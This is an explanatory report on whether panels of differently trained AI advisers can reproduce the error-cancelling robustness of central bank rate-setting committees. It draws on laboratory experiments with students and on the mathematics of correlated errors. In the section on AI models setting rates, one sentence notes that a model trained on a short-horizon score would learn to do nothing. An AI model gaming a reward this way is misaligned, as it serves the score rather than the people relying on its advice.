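# Can ensembles of differently trained AI advisers reproduce the robustness of policy committees?

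## Rate-setting committees, AI advisers and the question

A monetary policy committee is the group of officials at a central bank that sets its interest rate. Most central banks give this decision to a committee rather than one person, partly because several people whose mistakes differ should decide better than one. Central banks now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare the decision, and anyone can put the same question to half a dozen AI models and combine the answers. The result resembles a committee, but it is less clear whether it protects against error as a committee does, because developers train the models on much of the same text, which may lead them to make the same mistakes.

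### What a committee decides, and on what information

In the United States the committee is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). Its twelve voting members, according to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, are the seven governors in Washington, the president of the New York Reserve Bank and four of the other eleven regional presidents, who take turns. They set a target range for the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to one another overnight. A change there moves other interest rates, and through them spending, jobs and prices. The FOMC has eight scheduled meetings in 2026, and its chairman, Kevin Warsh, plans seven rate-setting meetings for 2027 and six for 2028, according to Gerlach (2026), in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?*

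The British equivalent, the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), has nine members who also vote eight times a year. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy* page describes their main task as keeping inflation at 2%. The majority decides, and the Governor breaks ties.

A rate-setting committee usually chooses between leaving the rate alone and moving it by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). On 28 October 2026 the FOMC voted 10–2 to keep its rate at 3.75–4%, when US consumer prices were 3.7% higher than a year before. The two dissenters wanted a rise of 25 basis points (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*).

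Members base their decisions on a great deal of information, most of it the same for everyone. Richard Lambert, then a member of the MPC, described the routine of 2005 in the Bank of England's *Inside the MPC*. Before each meeting, staff sent every member around 500 charts and tables. Members then spent a morning in presentations attended by as many as 100 people, and heard from the Bank's twelve regional agents, who kept in touch with roughly 8,000 businesses. In America, the regional Reserve Banks compile a comparable survey of local conditions, the "Beige Book", which comes out two weeks before each meeting (Philadelphia Fed, *A Day in the Life of the FOMC*). Some of the figures are wrong at the time of the meeting, and statisticians revise them later.

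No member finds out quickly whether the last decision was right, because firms and employers change prices and wages only occasionally. According to *About a rate of (general) interest* (Burr and Willems, 2024), before the pandemic about one UK price in five changed in any given month, and employers typically reset wages once a year. The Bank of England therefore estimates that a rate change takes around 18 to 24 months to have its full effect. The committee meets eight times a year, so it makes another twelve to sixteen decisions in that time.

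The effect is also small compared with everything else that moves prices. Burr and Willems collect estimates for the UK in which an unexpected rise of a full percentage point lowers the price level by 0.3% to 1.0%, with the peak effect usually coming one to three years later. If the effect shrinks in proportion, a mistaken move of 25 basis points shifts prices by 0.25% at most, which a jump in energy costs can easily hide. The MPC began to raise its rate from 0.1% in December 2021, and inflation peaked at 11.1% the following October. Even for an episode this large, economists need models to estimate how much lower the peak would have been if the MPC had started earlier. An objection from a colleague at the meeting is a much faster check on a decision than the inflation figures.

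### From one person to a committee

*Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005) cites a 1999 survey in which 79 of 88 central banks used some form of committee to set monetary policy. These committees are small, averaging 9.5 people at central banks with an inflation target, according to the 2024 count in Central Banking's *MPCs largest in inflation-targeting central banks*.

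Until May 1997 one politician, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), set Britain's interest rate. On 6 May, four days after taking office, Gordon Brown handed the decision to a new committee at the Bank of England. The Treasury's announcement, reproduced in UKPOL's *Chancellor announces new framework for Monetary Policy* (1997), contrasted the committee with "the current personalised system of decision-making". Brown's letter to the Governor, reprinted in the Bank of England's *Changes at the BoE*, repeated a manifesto promise to make such decisions "free from short-term political manipulation". Each member would have one vote, and the published minutes would record how each had voted and why any had dissented.

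The reform replaced one person with nine, a politician with officials and outside experts, and a target of "2.5% or less" with one of 2.5%. Because these changes came together, economists cannot tell from Britain's record after 1997 how much of any improvement came from having nine people decide, which is one reason they turned to laboratory experiments.

The case for a committee rests on pooling and interaction. With pooling, if one member's estimate of the right rate is too high and another's is too low, the errors partly cancel. This works only if the members differ. In a June 2026 speech, Martin Kocher, governor of the Austrian central bank and a member of the European Central Bank's Governing Council, called heterogeneity among members "the key prerequisite" for a committee to beat a single decision-maker, provided that all of them pursue the same goal (Kocher, 2026). With interaction,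 members can also improve each other's judgment. Lambert wrote for the Bank of England that members of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) can share information, learn from each other and change their minds when they hear a good argument.

### AI advisers and how developers train them

In this report, an AI adviser is an AI model that gives decision-makers a forecast, a judgment or a recommended decision. Central banks already have some. A machine learning model has helped prepare the European Central Bank's rate decisions since the end of 2022, according to Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026). Another, at the Czech National Bank, forecasts quarterly growth with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). Both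 are specialised forecasting programs. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are more general. They can read the briefing pack, argue for a rate and answer objections.

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they gather an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If the passage begins "the committee voted to raise interest" and the next token is "rates", a model that gave "rates" a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of about 0.1, while one that gave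 it 0.01 receives a penalty of about 4.6. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

In the second stage, post-training, developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. They train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which people, other models or automatic checks score the model's answers. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

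The pretraining penalty depends on how well a model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. If many writers repeat the same mistake about what caused an earlier inflation, for example, a model lowers its penalty by predicting that mistake. Post-training can correct some of these mistakes, but only where someone knows the right answer and thinks to reward it.

AI advisers can be "differently trained" to varying degrees. Two models may come from one pretraining run and differ only in later tuning, for instance because a central bank has trained one of them further on its own archive. Such models belong to one model family and share nearly everything they learned from text. Two models may also come from different developers, who chose their own data, design and tuning. In principle, a developer could go further and pretrain a model on text that the others lack.

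Even rival developers train on overlapping text. They all draw on the same public internet, and the cheapest way to get it in bulk is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It supplied more than half of the training mix for both OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and Meta's first Llama model in 2023. Almost everyone adds Wikipedia, digitised books, scientific papers and computer code, because good text is scarce. Some developers also train on the outputs of other companies' models, and AI-written text ends up on the web that everybody collects. The overlap is probably worse than average in monetary policy, because the world has had only a few great inflations, and the central bank reports, textbooks and newspaper columns about them are much the same for every developer.

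### Three kinds of group

People use "AI committee" for arrangements that have little in common.

In the simplest ensemble, a prompt tells one model to play several characters, or personas. A user might ask the model to answer as each of the twelve FOMC members in turn and then count the votes. The same parameters produce all twelve answers, even though the answers will differ and may read like a real debate. If the model overestimates how quickly interest rates affect the economy, the persona who wants higher rates and the persona who wants lower ones will probably both reason from that error.

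An ensemble is a set of AI advisers whose outputs are combined into one answer, for example by taking the median of nine recommended rates. Here the members are separate models, with any differences that come from their training. Asking one model the same question nine times makes a very weak ensemble, because combining the answers reduces the randomness in the model's wording and choices but doesn't correct its consistent mistakes.

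On a mixed panel of people and AI advisers, the people may keep all the votes and treat the models as staff, or a model may have its own vote. Such a panel can draw on information that no training text contains, such as what a business owner told one of the Bank's agents last week. It also raises a question of responsibility, because the nine members of the MPC answer individually for their votes. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, asks who answers for a judgment when AI has shaped the information behind it. Letting models vote would make that question harder.

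### Four meanings of robustness

To call a committee robust can mean any of four things:

- Its average decision is better. If 4% turns out to have been the right rate, a committee that typically misses by 20 basis points beats a governor who typically misses by 30.
- It makes fewer very bad decisions. A committee with the same average miss as the governor is still safer if it never sets 2% when the economy needs 5%.
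- It notices errors in time. Having kept the rate too low, a committee changes course after three months because one member keeps arguing for a rise, and does not wait two years for the inflation figures to settle the matter.
- It resists outside pressure. A committee holds its rate the week before an election although the government wants a cut.

A group can have some of these properties and lack others. Taking the median of nine votes prevents some very bad decisions by making a single absurd vote harmless. But it also discards the vote of a member who has spotted an error before everyone else, unless the others hear that member out.

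Resistance to pressure has the least to do with how members' errors are related. To change an MPC decision, a government has to win over five people, not one. It can change the membership through appointments, but fixed terms make that slow. Governor Lisa Cook still had a vote at the FOMC meeting of October 2026, six days before the midterm elections, and was one of two dissenters, although President Donald Trump has tried to fire her, as Gioino noted. With an ensemble, the pressure would fall on whoever picks the models, writes their instructions or decides when to update them. If one office does all three, nine models offer no more resistance than one, however different their errors.

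### The argument and the case against it

The hope that AI advisers could do a committee's work comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Committees are more robust than individuals.
2. They are more robust because their members' errors are partly independent, and because members interact: they inform, question and correct one another.
3. Differently trained AI models make errors that are about as independent as those of committee members.
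4. Some workable procedure turns the differences among the models into corrected errors.

If all four premises hold, an ensemble of differently trained advisers should reproduce the robustness of a committee. The fourth is easy to overlook. Disagreement among nine models corrects errors only if an aggregation rule, such as an average, a median or a majority vote, or an exchange of arguments turns their views into a better decision than one of them would have given.

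Critics mainly dispute premise 3, that the models' errors are independent. They argue that models pretrained on overlapping text pick up the same misconceptions and so make shared errors, in which several models are wrong at once and in the same direction. If nine forecasts are all too low, their average is also too low. Worse, readers may take their agreement for confirmation.

The claim is plausible, but overlap in the training data does not establish it. Two models can share most of their training text and still err on different questions, because their design, tuning and instructions differ. The argument also does not require full independence, which no human committee has. The members of the MPC see the same 500 charts and hear the same presentations, and most of them trained as economists. Lambert argued for appointing outsiders on the grounds that the Bank's own staff would offer too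 narrow a range of experience. The comparison therefore depends on the error correlation ρ, which runs from 0, when two advisers' errors are unrelated, to 1, when they move together exactly. For premise 3 to hold, ρ among models must be about as low as it is among the people who now set interest rates. Researchers have measured how often language models err together.

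## What committees did better than individuals in the laboratory

To test whether committees really are more robust than individuals, economists have put students in the governor's chair.

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, left the FOMC with the impression that committees "tend to be inertial". He and fellow economist John Morgan built a game to test that impression. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000; published in a journal in 2005) describes how 100 Princeton students played it. *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) reports a repeat of the experiment with 252 students at Berkeley.

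### How the game works

A student sits at a computer and sets an interest rate for 20 quarters, or five years. The aim is to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%. After each decision the screen shows the new figures, which come from two equations that the student never sees:

Uₜ − 5 = 0.6(Uₜ₋₁ − 5) + 0.3(iₜ₋₁ − πₜ₋₁ − 5) − Gₜ + eₜ

πₜ = 0.4πₜ₋₁ + 0.3πₜ₋₂ + 0.2πₜ₋₃ + 0.1πₜ₋₄ − 0.5(Uₜ₋₁ − 5) + wₜ

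U is unemployment, i is the interest rate the student sets, π is inflation and t is the quarter. In the first equation, unemployment drifts back towards 5% but rises if the real interest rate, i − π, was above 5% in the previous quarter. In the second, inflation follows a weighted average of its own last four values, and goes up if unemployment was below 5%. Each quarter, the computer draws new values between −0.25 and 0.25 for the noise terms, e and w.

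G, the hidden shock, starts at zero. In one of the first ten quarters, chosen at random, it jumps permanently to +0.3 or −0.3, as if the government had raised or cut its spending. Students know that demand will change during those ten quarters, but not when, in which direction, by how much or for how long. A jump to +0.3 raises the real rate that keeps the economy steady from 5% to 6%, so the student should raise the interest rate.

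Suppose the student misses the jump and leaves the interest rate at its starting value of 7%. Without noise, unemployment falls to 4.7% in the quarter of the shock while inflation stays at 2%, a change that is easy to mistake for chance. Three quarters later, unemployment is 4.2% and inflation is 2.5%. By the eighth quarter, both are at 3.6%, and the rise in inflation has lowered the real interest rate from 5% to 3.4%. The lower real rate stimulates the economy further, and inflation climbs faster the longer the student waits.

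The score for a quarter is 100 − 10|U − 5| − 10|π − 2|, so the student loses one point for each tenth of a percentage point that unemployment or inflation is off target. In that eighth quarter the student would get 100 − 14 − 16 = 70. Changing the rate by any amount takes off another 10 points that quarter. Blinder and Morgan added this penalty because students in trial runs fiddled with the rate almost every quarter. The score for a whole game is the average of its 20 quarters, so one change lowers it by only half a point.

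Each student first played several games alone. The same students then played as a group around one screen, talking as much as they liked, and everyone received the group's score. Later they played alone again. Because the same people played both ways, a difference between groups and individuals cannot come from one side having better players.

### Better averages and fewer disasters

At Princeton, groups of five averaged 88.3 out of 100 and individuals averaged 85.3. At Berkeley, groups averaged 86.6 and individuals 81.1. The Berkeley groups had four or eight members, but size made little difference. The groups' shortfall from 100 was a fifth smaller than the individuals' at Princeton and almost 30% smaller at Berkeley, although noise makes a perfect score unattainable.

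Groups and individuals differed more in their bad results than in their average scores. The standard deviation of scores at Princeton was 10.1 for individuals and 4.7 for groups. A score two standard deviations below average was about 65 for an individual and 79 for a group. Individuals also made their first rate change in the wrong direction in 15.7% of games, compared with 9.5% for groups.

A third experiment supports the same conclusion. Lombardelli and colleagues, then at the Bank of England, recruited 170 students at the London School of Economics (LSE) into 34 committees of five. Their economy had output where Blinder and Morgan's had unemployment, and a game lasted ten quarters. Players lost four times as many points for missing a target (the score was 100 − 40|output − 5| − 40|inflation − 2.5|), so a bad player could easily score below zero. In committee, each member voted at a separate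 computer and the program adopted the median vote.

Committees scored 68 on average and individuals 41. For comparison, Lombardelli and colleagues derived a near-optimal rule from the true equations and applied it with knowledge of the shock. The rule scored 85, so committees closed about 60% of the gap between individuals and the rule.

The best individual in each committee averaged 65 when playing alone. The committee scored three points higher, but that difference is statistically weak. Lombardelli and colleagues used the final scores to identify the best player, however, which overstates the ability of anyone who happened to be lucky. A government has to choose a governor without knowing how well each candidate would perform.

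Committees in London had almost no very bad results. Some individuals scored far below zero, while the worst committee game ended at −1.8. That is still a poor score, since it means output and inflation together missed their targets by about 2.5 percentage points in an average quarter. Committee scores also varied less. The range containing the middle half of their scores was half as wide as the range for the median players in the solo games. Low scores improved most. The cutoff for the bottom quarter rose by 28 points, compared with 10 points for the top quarter's cutoff.

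Of the four meanings of robustness, the experiments support better average decisions and, even more clearly, fewer very bad ones. They offer much less evidence about noticing errors in time. Blinder and Morgan counted the quarters between the shock and the first rate change. At Princeton the average was 2.30 for groups and 2.45 for individuals, a difference well within chance, and at Berkeley it was about 3.3 for both. Committees therefore reacted about as fast as individuals, although Blinder had expected them to be slower. The count is also little evidence of how fast players reversed their own mistakes, which is what a central bank would most like to know. The experiments did not test resistance to outside pressure, since nobody lobbied the players or threatened to fire them.

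### Where the gain came from

Lombardelli and colleagues considered two explanations for why committees did better. One is that the majority can outvote members who play badly. If five members vote for 3%, 4%, 4%, 5% and 12%, the median is 4%, and it would still be 4% if the last member had voted for 50%. The other explanation is that members learn from seeing each other's votes.

Lombardelli and colleagues split the committees' advantage into two parts by ranking the five members of each committee by solo score and taking the third, the median player. A few very bad players drag down the average solo score but not the median player's, so the gap between those two scores measures how much a committee gains by neutralising bad play. They attributed the remaining gap, between the median player and the committee, to pooled judgment and learning. Both parts were statistically significant. Even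 in the last solo rounds, when everyone had plenty of practice, the median player scored 12.9 points less than the committee had.

That remainder is hard to interpret because the program took a new median every quarter, and the members who were wrong in one quarter were not necessarily wrong in the next. For example, one player might react too late to the shock and another might overreact to noise a year later, but each time the other four keep the rate where it should be. A committee can therefore do better than its own median member even if its members learn nothing from each other.

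The amount by which players varied the rate within a game fits this reading. 92% of individuals varied it more than the near-optimal rule did, but only 9% of committees did. If committee play had taught the students to vary the rate less, they should have kept doing so when they went back to playing alone. They varied it only slightly less than before, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the median had probably been cancelling out their excess changes.

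For AI advisers, much depends on whether committees did better because their members' errors cancelled or because members learned from one another. Cancelling works on any set of votes whose errors differ, so a program that takes the median of nine models could provide this benefit. Learning requires the models to see one another's answers and use them well. Unfortunately, neither laboratory had people vote blind. Blinder and Morgan's groups talked, and members of the London committees always saw the other four votes, without names, before the next decision.

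In the London experiment, every committee played four games with discussion and four without, in random order. They averaged 67 with discussion and 69 without, a difference small enough to be chance. Some groups discussed how the economy might work, while others only haggled over the rate. In a game this simple, members may learn most of what a colleague could explain from the colleague's vote alone. Discussion had helped in earlier trials on the Bank of England's staff. The London result doesn't settle whether discussion improves harder decisions, for people or for AI models.

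Blinder and Morgan also looked for features that would make one group better than another, and mostly failed to find them:

- **A leader.** In about half of the Berkeley groups, the member with the best solo score became leader, announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. These leaders had outscored the others by 10.8 points on average. Yet after an adjustment for members' ability, groups with a leader did 0.16 points worse than those without, which is indistinguishable from zero. The leaders had little real power, since ties were rare.
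- **Unanimity.** Princeton groups scored 88.0 under majority rule and 88.6 when all five had to agree. In practice the last one or two members fell in line as soon as the others had made up their minds.
- **A spread of skill.** Groups that mixed strong and weak players did no better or worse than groups of equals with the same average.

The last result is compatible with the idea that a committee needs members who differ, because skill is a narrow measure of difference. Averaging views helps when two equally good players make opposite mistakes, but not when two players of very different ability both react too late. At Princeton, the score of the average, median or best player only weakly predicted how well the group would do.

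### Members who all see the same data

These committees outperformed individuals even though their members had no private information to share and all saw the same unemployment and inflation figures.

This is easier to see in a companion experiment at Princeton, which involves no economics. A computer draws balls from an urn that is half blue and half red. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changes to 70:30, and players have to say which colour is now more common. They lose points for waiting. Groups of five named the right colour 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for individuals. The groups' scores were 3.7% higher, close to their 3.5% advantage in the interest rate game. Since everyone in a group watched the same draws, the gain must have come from how the five members interpreted them.

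That is mildly encouraging for AI ensembles, whose members also learn from much the same evidence. But the students were different people, and in the interest rate game each had first played alone against different random shocks. Blinder and Morgan suspect that these shocks gave members different ideas about how the economy worked before they joined the group.

Shared experience can also produce a shared mistake. In a questionnaire from the London experiment, students estimated several features of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1, both before and after playing. One was how strongly output responds to the interest rate, where the right answer was 0.5. Before the game a typical student was off by about 0.2, but the errors cancelled almost perfectly and the average answer was 0.499. Afterwards the average was 0.649, so pooling the students' estimates would have given a panel the right answer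 before the game but not after it. Lombardelli and colleagues suggest that output reacts so visibly in the short run that players came to overrate its sensitivity.

On the other questions, the average answer was wrong from the start and often near the middle of the scale, as one would expect from guessing, so human committees make shared errors too.

### How far the results carry

Practice is the most serious complication. Students got better as they went along, and they played in committee after they had played alone. The scores by stage show how much this could matter:

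| Experiment | Alone, before | In committee | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, Blinder and Morgan | 77 | 87 | 85 |
| LSE, Lombardelli and colleagues | about 31 | 68 | 51 |

Practice may explain part of the rise in scores when players formed committees, but it cannot explain why scores fell when the committees broke up. The headline comparisons set committee scores against the average of the solo scores from before and after, which removes the effect of practice if players improve at a steady pace. If committees are compared only with the later solo games, their advantage shrinks from 5.5 points to about 2 at Berkeley, and from 27 to 17 in London. This comparison understates the advantage because the players had by then benefited from all the committee games.

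Players may well have learned from the committee itself. At Princeton, students did not improve during their first ten solo games, but scored about 3% higher alone after their first spell in a group. In London, the weakest players improved most. People carry such lessons into the next meeting, but an AI model with fixed parameters does so only if someone saves the record and shows it to the model or trains the model on it.

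The experiments probably make committees look better than they would with professionals, because the players were students. Berkeley students scored lower alone than Princeton students and gained more from working together. Pooling both samples, Blinder and Morgan estimate that members who average 75 alone can expect about 86 as a group, while members who average 85 can expect about 90. Some of that pattern is bound to be luck, since a group whose members happened to do badly in their solo games will tend to do better together. But experts also make fewer bad decisions for a group to outvote, and the same would be true of a panel of very capable AI models.

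The laboratory also gave its players much faster feedback than real central bankers get. A student at Berkeley played 36 games of five years each, or 180 simulated years of monetary policy in an hour and a half, and saw a score after every quarter. A real committee member waits up to two years to see the full effect of one decision, and never learns what would have happened otherwise. If the London committees gained by learning from votes and scores together, a real committee will gain more slowly. The cancelling of individual errors does not need feedback, so it should carry over better to real committees. However, the students had no staff, no forecasts and no idea of how the simulated economy worked. Blinder and Morgan argue that this left them about as perplexed as real central bankers, who face a far more complicated economy.

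The players also had no reason to disagree about goals, because the score gave them all the same one. Members of the FOMC may weigh jobs against inflation differently, in which case a vote settles a conflict as well as pooling judgments. Real committee members also know different things, which should give them more to pool than these students had. The shocks in the experiment were also ordinary ones. Blinder and Morgan, who published their second study during the 2008 financial crisis, warn that leadership might matter more in a crisis.

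### AI models in the governor's chair

The game is easy to set up for a machine, and several groups have built something like it. The closest equivalent is *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026), which connects a small language model to six simulated economies of the type that central banks use for analysis. Each turn, the model receives the state of the economy and a signal of how economic news has changed, then picks a policy action, and the simulator works out the next quarter. As of October 2026, the paper's tables had only placeholders for the language model's scores.

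They found that cutting the interest rate by hand in a simulated recession raised the loss over a short horizon from 216 to 248, although a cut is the textbook response. The harm from the cut came immediately, while the benefits came after the scoring window had closed. Every model trained on such a score would learn to do nothing.

Other programs, which don't use language, have learned to set interest rates by reinforcement learning in a simulated economy. Flak (2025), in *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy*, trained one without giving it the economy's equations or all of the data. It still beat standard Taylor rules, simple formulas that set the rate from inflation and the state of the economy.

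In 2024, Hinterlang and Taenzer trained a program on a model of the US economy fitted to data from 1987 to 2007. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the program's interest-rate rule cut the central bank's loss by more than 35% compared with Taylor rules and with the rates the Federal Reserve actually set. The program had an advantage over the Federal Reserve, because it trained on a model estimated from the same years. But its rule also held inflation and output steadier than Taylor rules did in eleven other models of the economy.

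All of these are single policymakers. *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also has a single central bank, which can be run by a language model or a learning program. The results show that a machine can play this kind of game well, but they cannot show whether several machines play it better than one.

The closest evidence on groups of models comes from a different game. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of language models with groups of people on a task where players share a goal but have imperfect information about one another's moves. As the title indicates, the models were more volatile and too eager to act. Most individuals in the London experiment had the same weakness, and committees largely corrected it. That correction works if members act too readily at different times, but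 if a whole panel of models tends to do so at the same time, the median will move with them.

Nobody seems to have published scores for a committee of AI models in Blinder and Morgan's game, or in any other rate-setting game where a committee competes with its own members. A cheap test would have models from several developers play alone, then as a committee that votes blind, and then as a committee whose members see each other's votes. Comparing solo play with blind voting would measure how much the models' errors cancel out, and comparing blind with open voting would measure how much the models learn from each other. The experiments on people never separated these two effects. The experimenter should change the coefficients first, because the original equations have been in print for over 20 years and are probably in every model's training data.

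## How correlated errors limit a panel of advisers

A panel can gain accuracy when its members' errors cancel out, even if the members learn nothing from one another. The size of this gain can be calculated from the number of members, their accuracy and the correlation between their errors, and the same formulas apply to people and AI models.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right. Suppose advisers choose between two answers, such as raising the interest rate or holding it, and one answer is correct. Each adviser is right with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half. Their errors are independent, so if one adviser is wrong, the others are no more likely to be wrong.

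With three advisers, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. Any of the three could be the one who errs, and each of those cases has probability p²(1 − p). So the majority is right with probability

P₃ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the chance that a majority is right is 0.343 (all three) + 0.441 (exactly two) = 78.4%. For a larger panel, adding up every case in which more than half are right gives the same probability, which is 90.1% for nine advisers. As the panel grows, the share of correct votes settles near 70%, so the chance that it falls below half approaches zero. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) shows that no other way of combining the votes would do better if both answers are equally likely beforehand.

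If their errors were independent, all nine advisers would be wrong together with probability 0.3⁹, or about once in 50,000 questions. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models that each erred on roughly a third of the questions, and all nine were wrong on 51 questions out of 1,000.

### Why secret ballots do not make votes independent

Advisers' votes can be correlated even if the advisers never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that anything that influences several votes at once will correlate them, and that voters usually share evidence, concepts and methods. For AI models, overlapping training text is one such influence.

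Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analyzed a jury in which the truth affects the votes only through a shared body of evidence. Adding jurors reduces mistakes in interpreting that evidence, but it doesn't correct for evidence that is misleading.

Suppose the evidence points to the right answer 90% of the time, and each adviser independently reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single adviser is right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, including those where the adviser misreads misleading evidence and so reaches the right answer. A majority of nine reads the evidence correctly 98% of the time, which makes it right in about 88% of cases. Even a panel of a million would be right in only 90%, because its members all rely on the same evidence. When that evidence misleads, a larger panel does worse, since a single adviser still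 reaches the right answer 20% of the time and a majority of nine only 2%.

### Ladha's extension to correlated votes

The political economist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's result still holds under limited correlation. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) restates the theorem, which takes only a few steps to derive.

Count the correct votes among *n* advisers. On average there are *np* of them. The majority goes wrong only if the count falls short of that average by at least d = n(p − ½). How likely this is depends on the variance of the count, σ², which measures how widely it swings from question to question. By a standard inequality, any quantity with variance σ² falls *d* or more below its average with a probability of at most σ²/(σ² + d²). The majority is therefore right with a probability of at least

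d²/(σ² + d²).

Correlation enters through σ². A single vote has variance p(1 − p), and if every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the count has variance

σ² = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

When ρ is zero, σ² grows in proportion to *n* while d² grows with n², so the guarantee approaches 100% as advisers are added. When ρ stays above zero, σ² also grows with n², and the guarantee levels off below 100%. For advisers who are each right 70% of the time with ρ = 0.2, the guarantee never passes 49%, however many vote.

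That figure is a guaranteed minimum and is often far too low. For nine independent advisers, the formula guarantees only 63%, but the true figure is 90%. Negatively correlated errors make the majority more accurate than independent errors would. Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme example, in which a bare majority is right on every question but its members keep changing. With nine advisers, five would be right each time, so the panel would always be right even though each adviser was right only 56% of the time.

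To get an actual error rate for a very large panel, one has to assume something about how the errors arise. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each adviser a hidden score on each question:

√ρ × (a factor common to all advisers) + √(1 − ρ) × (the adviser's own noise).

Both ingredients follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and an adviser errs when the score falls below a threshold τ. In a very large panel the noise washes out, and the majority errs whenever √ρ times the common factor is below τ. The error rate is therefore Φ(τ/√ρ), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. If advisers err 30% of the time, an infinitely large panel still errs 12% of the time at ρ = 0.2 and 27.5% at ρ = 0.77. (Here ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between the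 yes-or-no errors they produce.)

### The effective number of advisers

Numerical forecasts are simpler, and the answer is exact. Let each adviser's error have variance σ² and an average of zero, and let each pair of errors have correlation ρ. The error of the panel's average is the sum of the *n* errors divided by *n*. To find its variance, add the *n* individual variances, each σ², and the n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ², and divide by n²:

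[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

We can treat each adviser's error as the sum of a part that all advisers share, with variance ρσ², and a part unique to that adviser, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging across *n* advisers divides the variance of the unique part by *n* but does not reduce that of the shared part.

Now ask how many fully independent advisers would do equally well. The average of *m* independent advisers has variance σ²/m. Setting that equal to the formula above and solving for *m* gives the effective number of advisers:

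m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), in which Clemen and Winkler remarked that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

The table applies it to seven advisers who each miss the right interest rate by 30 basis points (the standard deviation of their errors).

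| Error correlation ρ | Effective number of seven | Ceiling for any panel | Typical miss of the seven's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | none | 11 basis points |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 5 | 17 basis points |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 23 basis points |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 27 basis points |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three leading language models and cites a range for human forecasters with a midpoint of 0.2. If both figures were sound, seven people would be worth about three independent advisers, and seven models would be worth little more than one. The end of this section discusses a problem with the measurement.

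Giving advisers different information helps less than one might hope. In Broomell and Budescu's model (*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, 2009), experts weigh several pieces of information, and their agreement depends most on how correlated those pieces are. Suppose one adviser watches only wages, another watches only services prices, and both read their data without error. If the two series have a correlation of 0.8, so do the advisers' judgments.

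### A bias common to all

So far the errors have averaged zero. Suppose instead that every adviser tends to recommend a rate that is too low by the same amount, *b*. The panel's average is then too low by *b* as well, and its expected squared error is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Averaging the answers of more advisers reduces their independent errors but not the bias they share. If the shared bias is 20 basis points and the independent errors are typically 30, one adviser typically misses by 36 basis points, the average of seven by 23, and the average of an unlimited number by 20.

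The correlation coefficient does not detect this kind of error, because its calculation subtracts each adviser's average error. A panel can have ρ = 0 and members who disagree widely, while their estimates still centre on the wrong value. The London students were in roughly this position after the interest-rate game, when their average estimate of how strongly output responds to rates was too high. Spiro's three models all overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so their mean was also too high. A central bank could estimate such a bias and subtract it if it had a long enough record of past forecasts, but it has no such record for rare events like a great inflation.

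### When two advisers make the same yes-or-no mistake

Often the practical question is whether a second adviser will catch the first one's mistake. Let E₁ be 1 when the first adviser errs and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ likewise. The advisers err with probabilities p₁ and p₂. (*p* now stands for the chance of being wrong.)

The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both err, so its average is the probability that both err. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is this probability minus p₁p₂. It also equals ρ times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Putting these together,

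P(both err) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If both advisers err 10% of the time, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. They err together in 1% of cases at ρ = 0, in 3.3% at ρ = 0.26 and in 4.2% at ρ = 0.36. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family.

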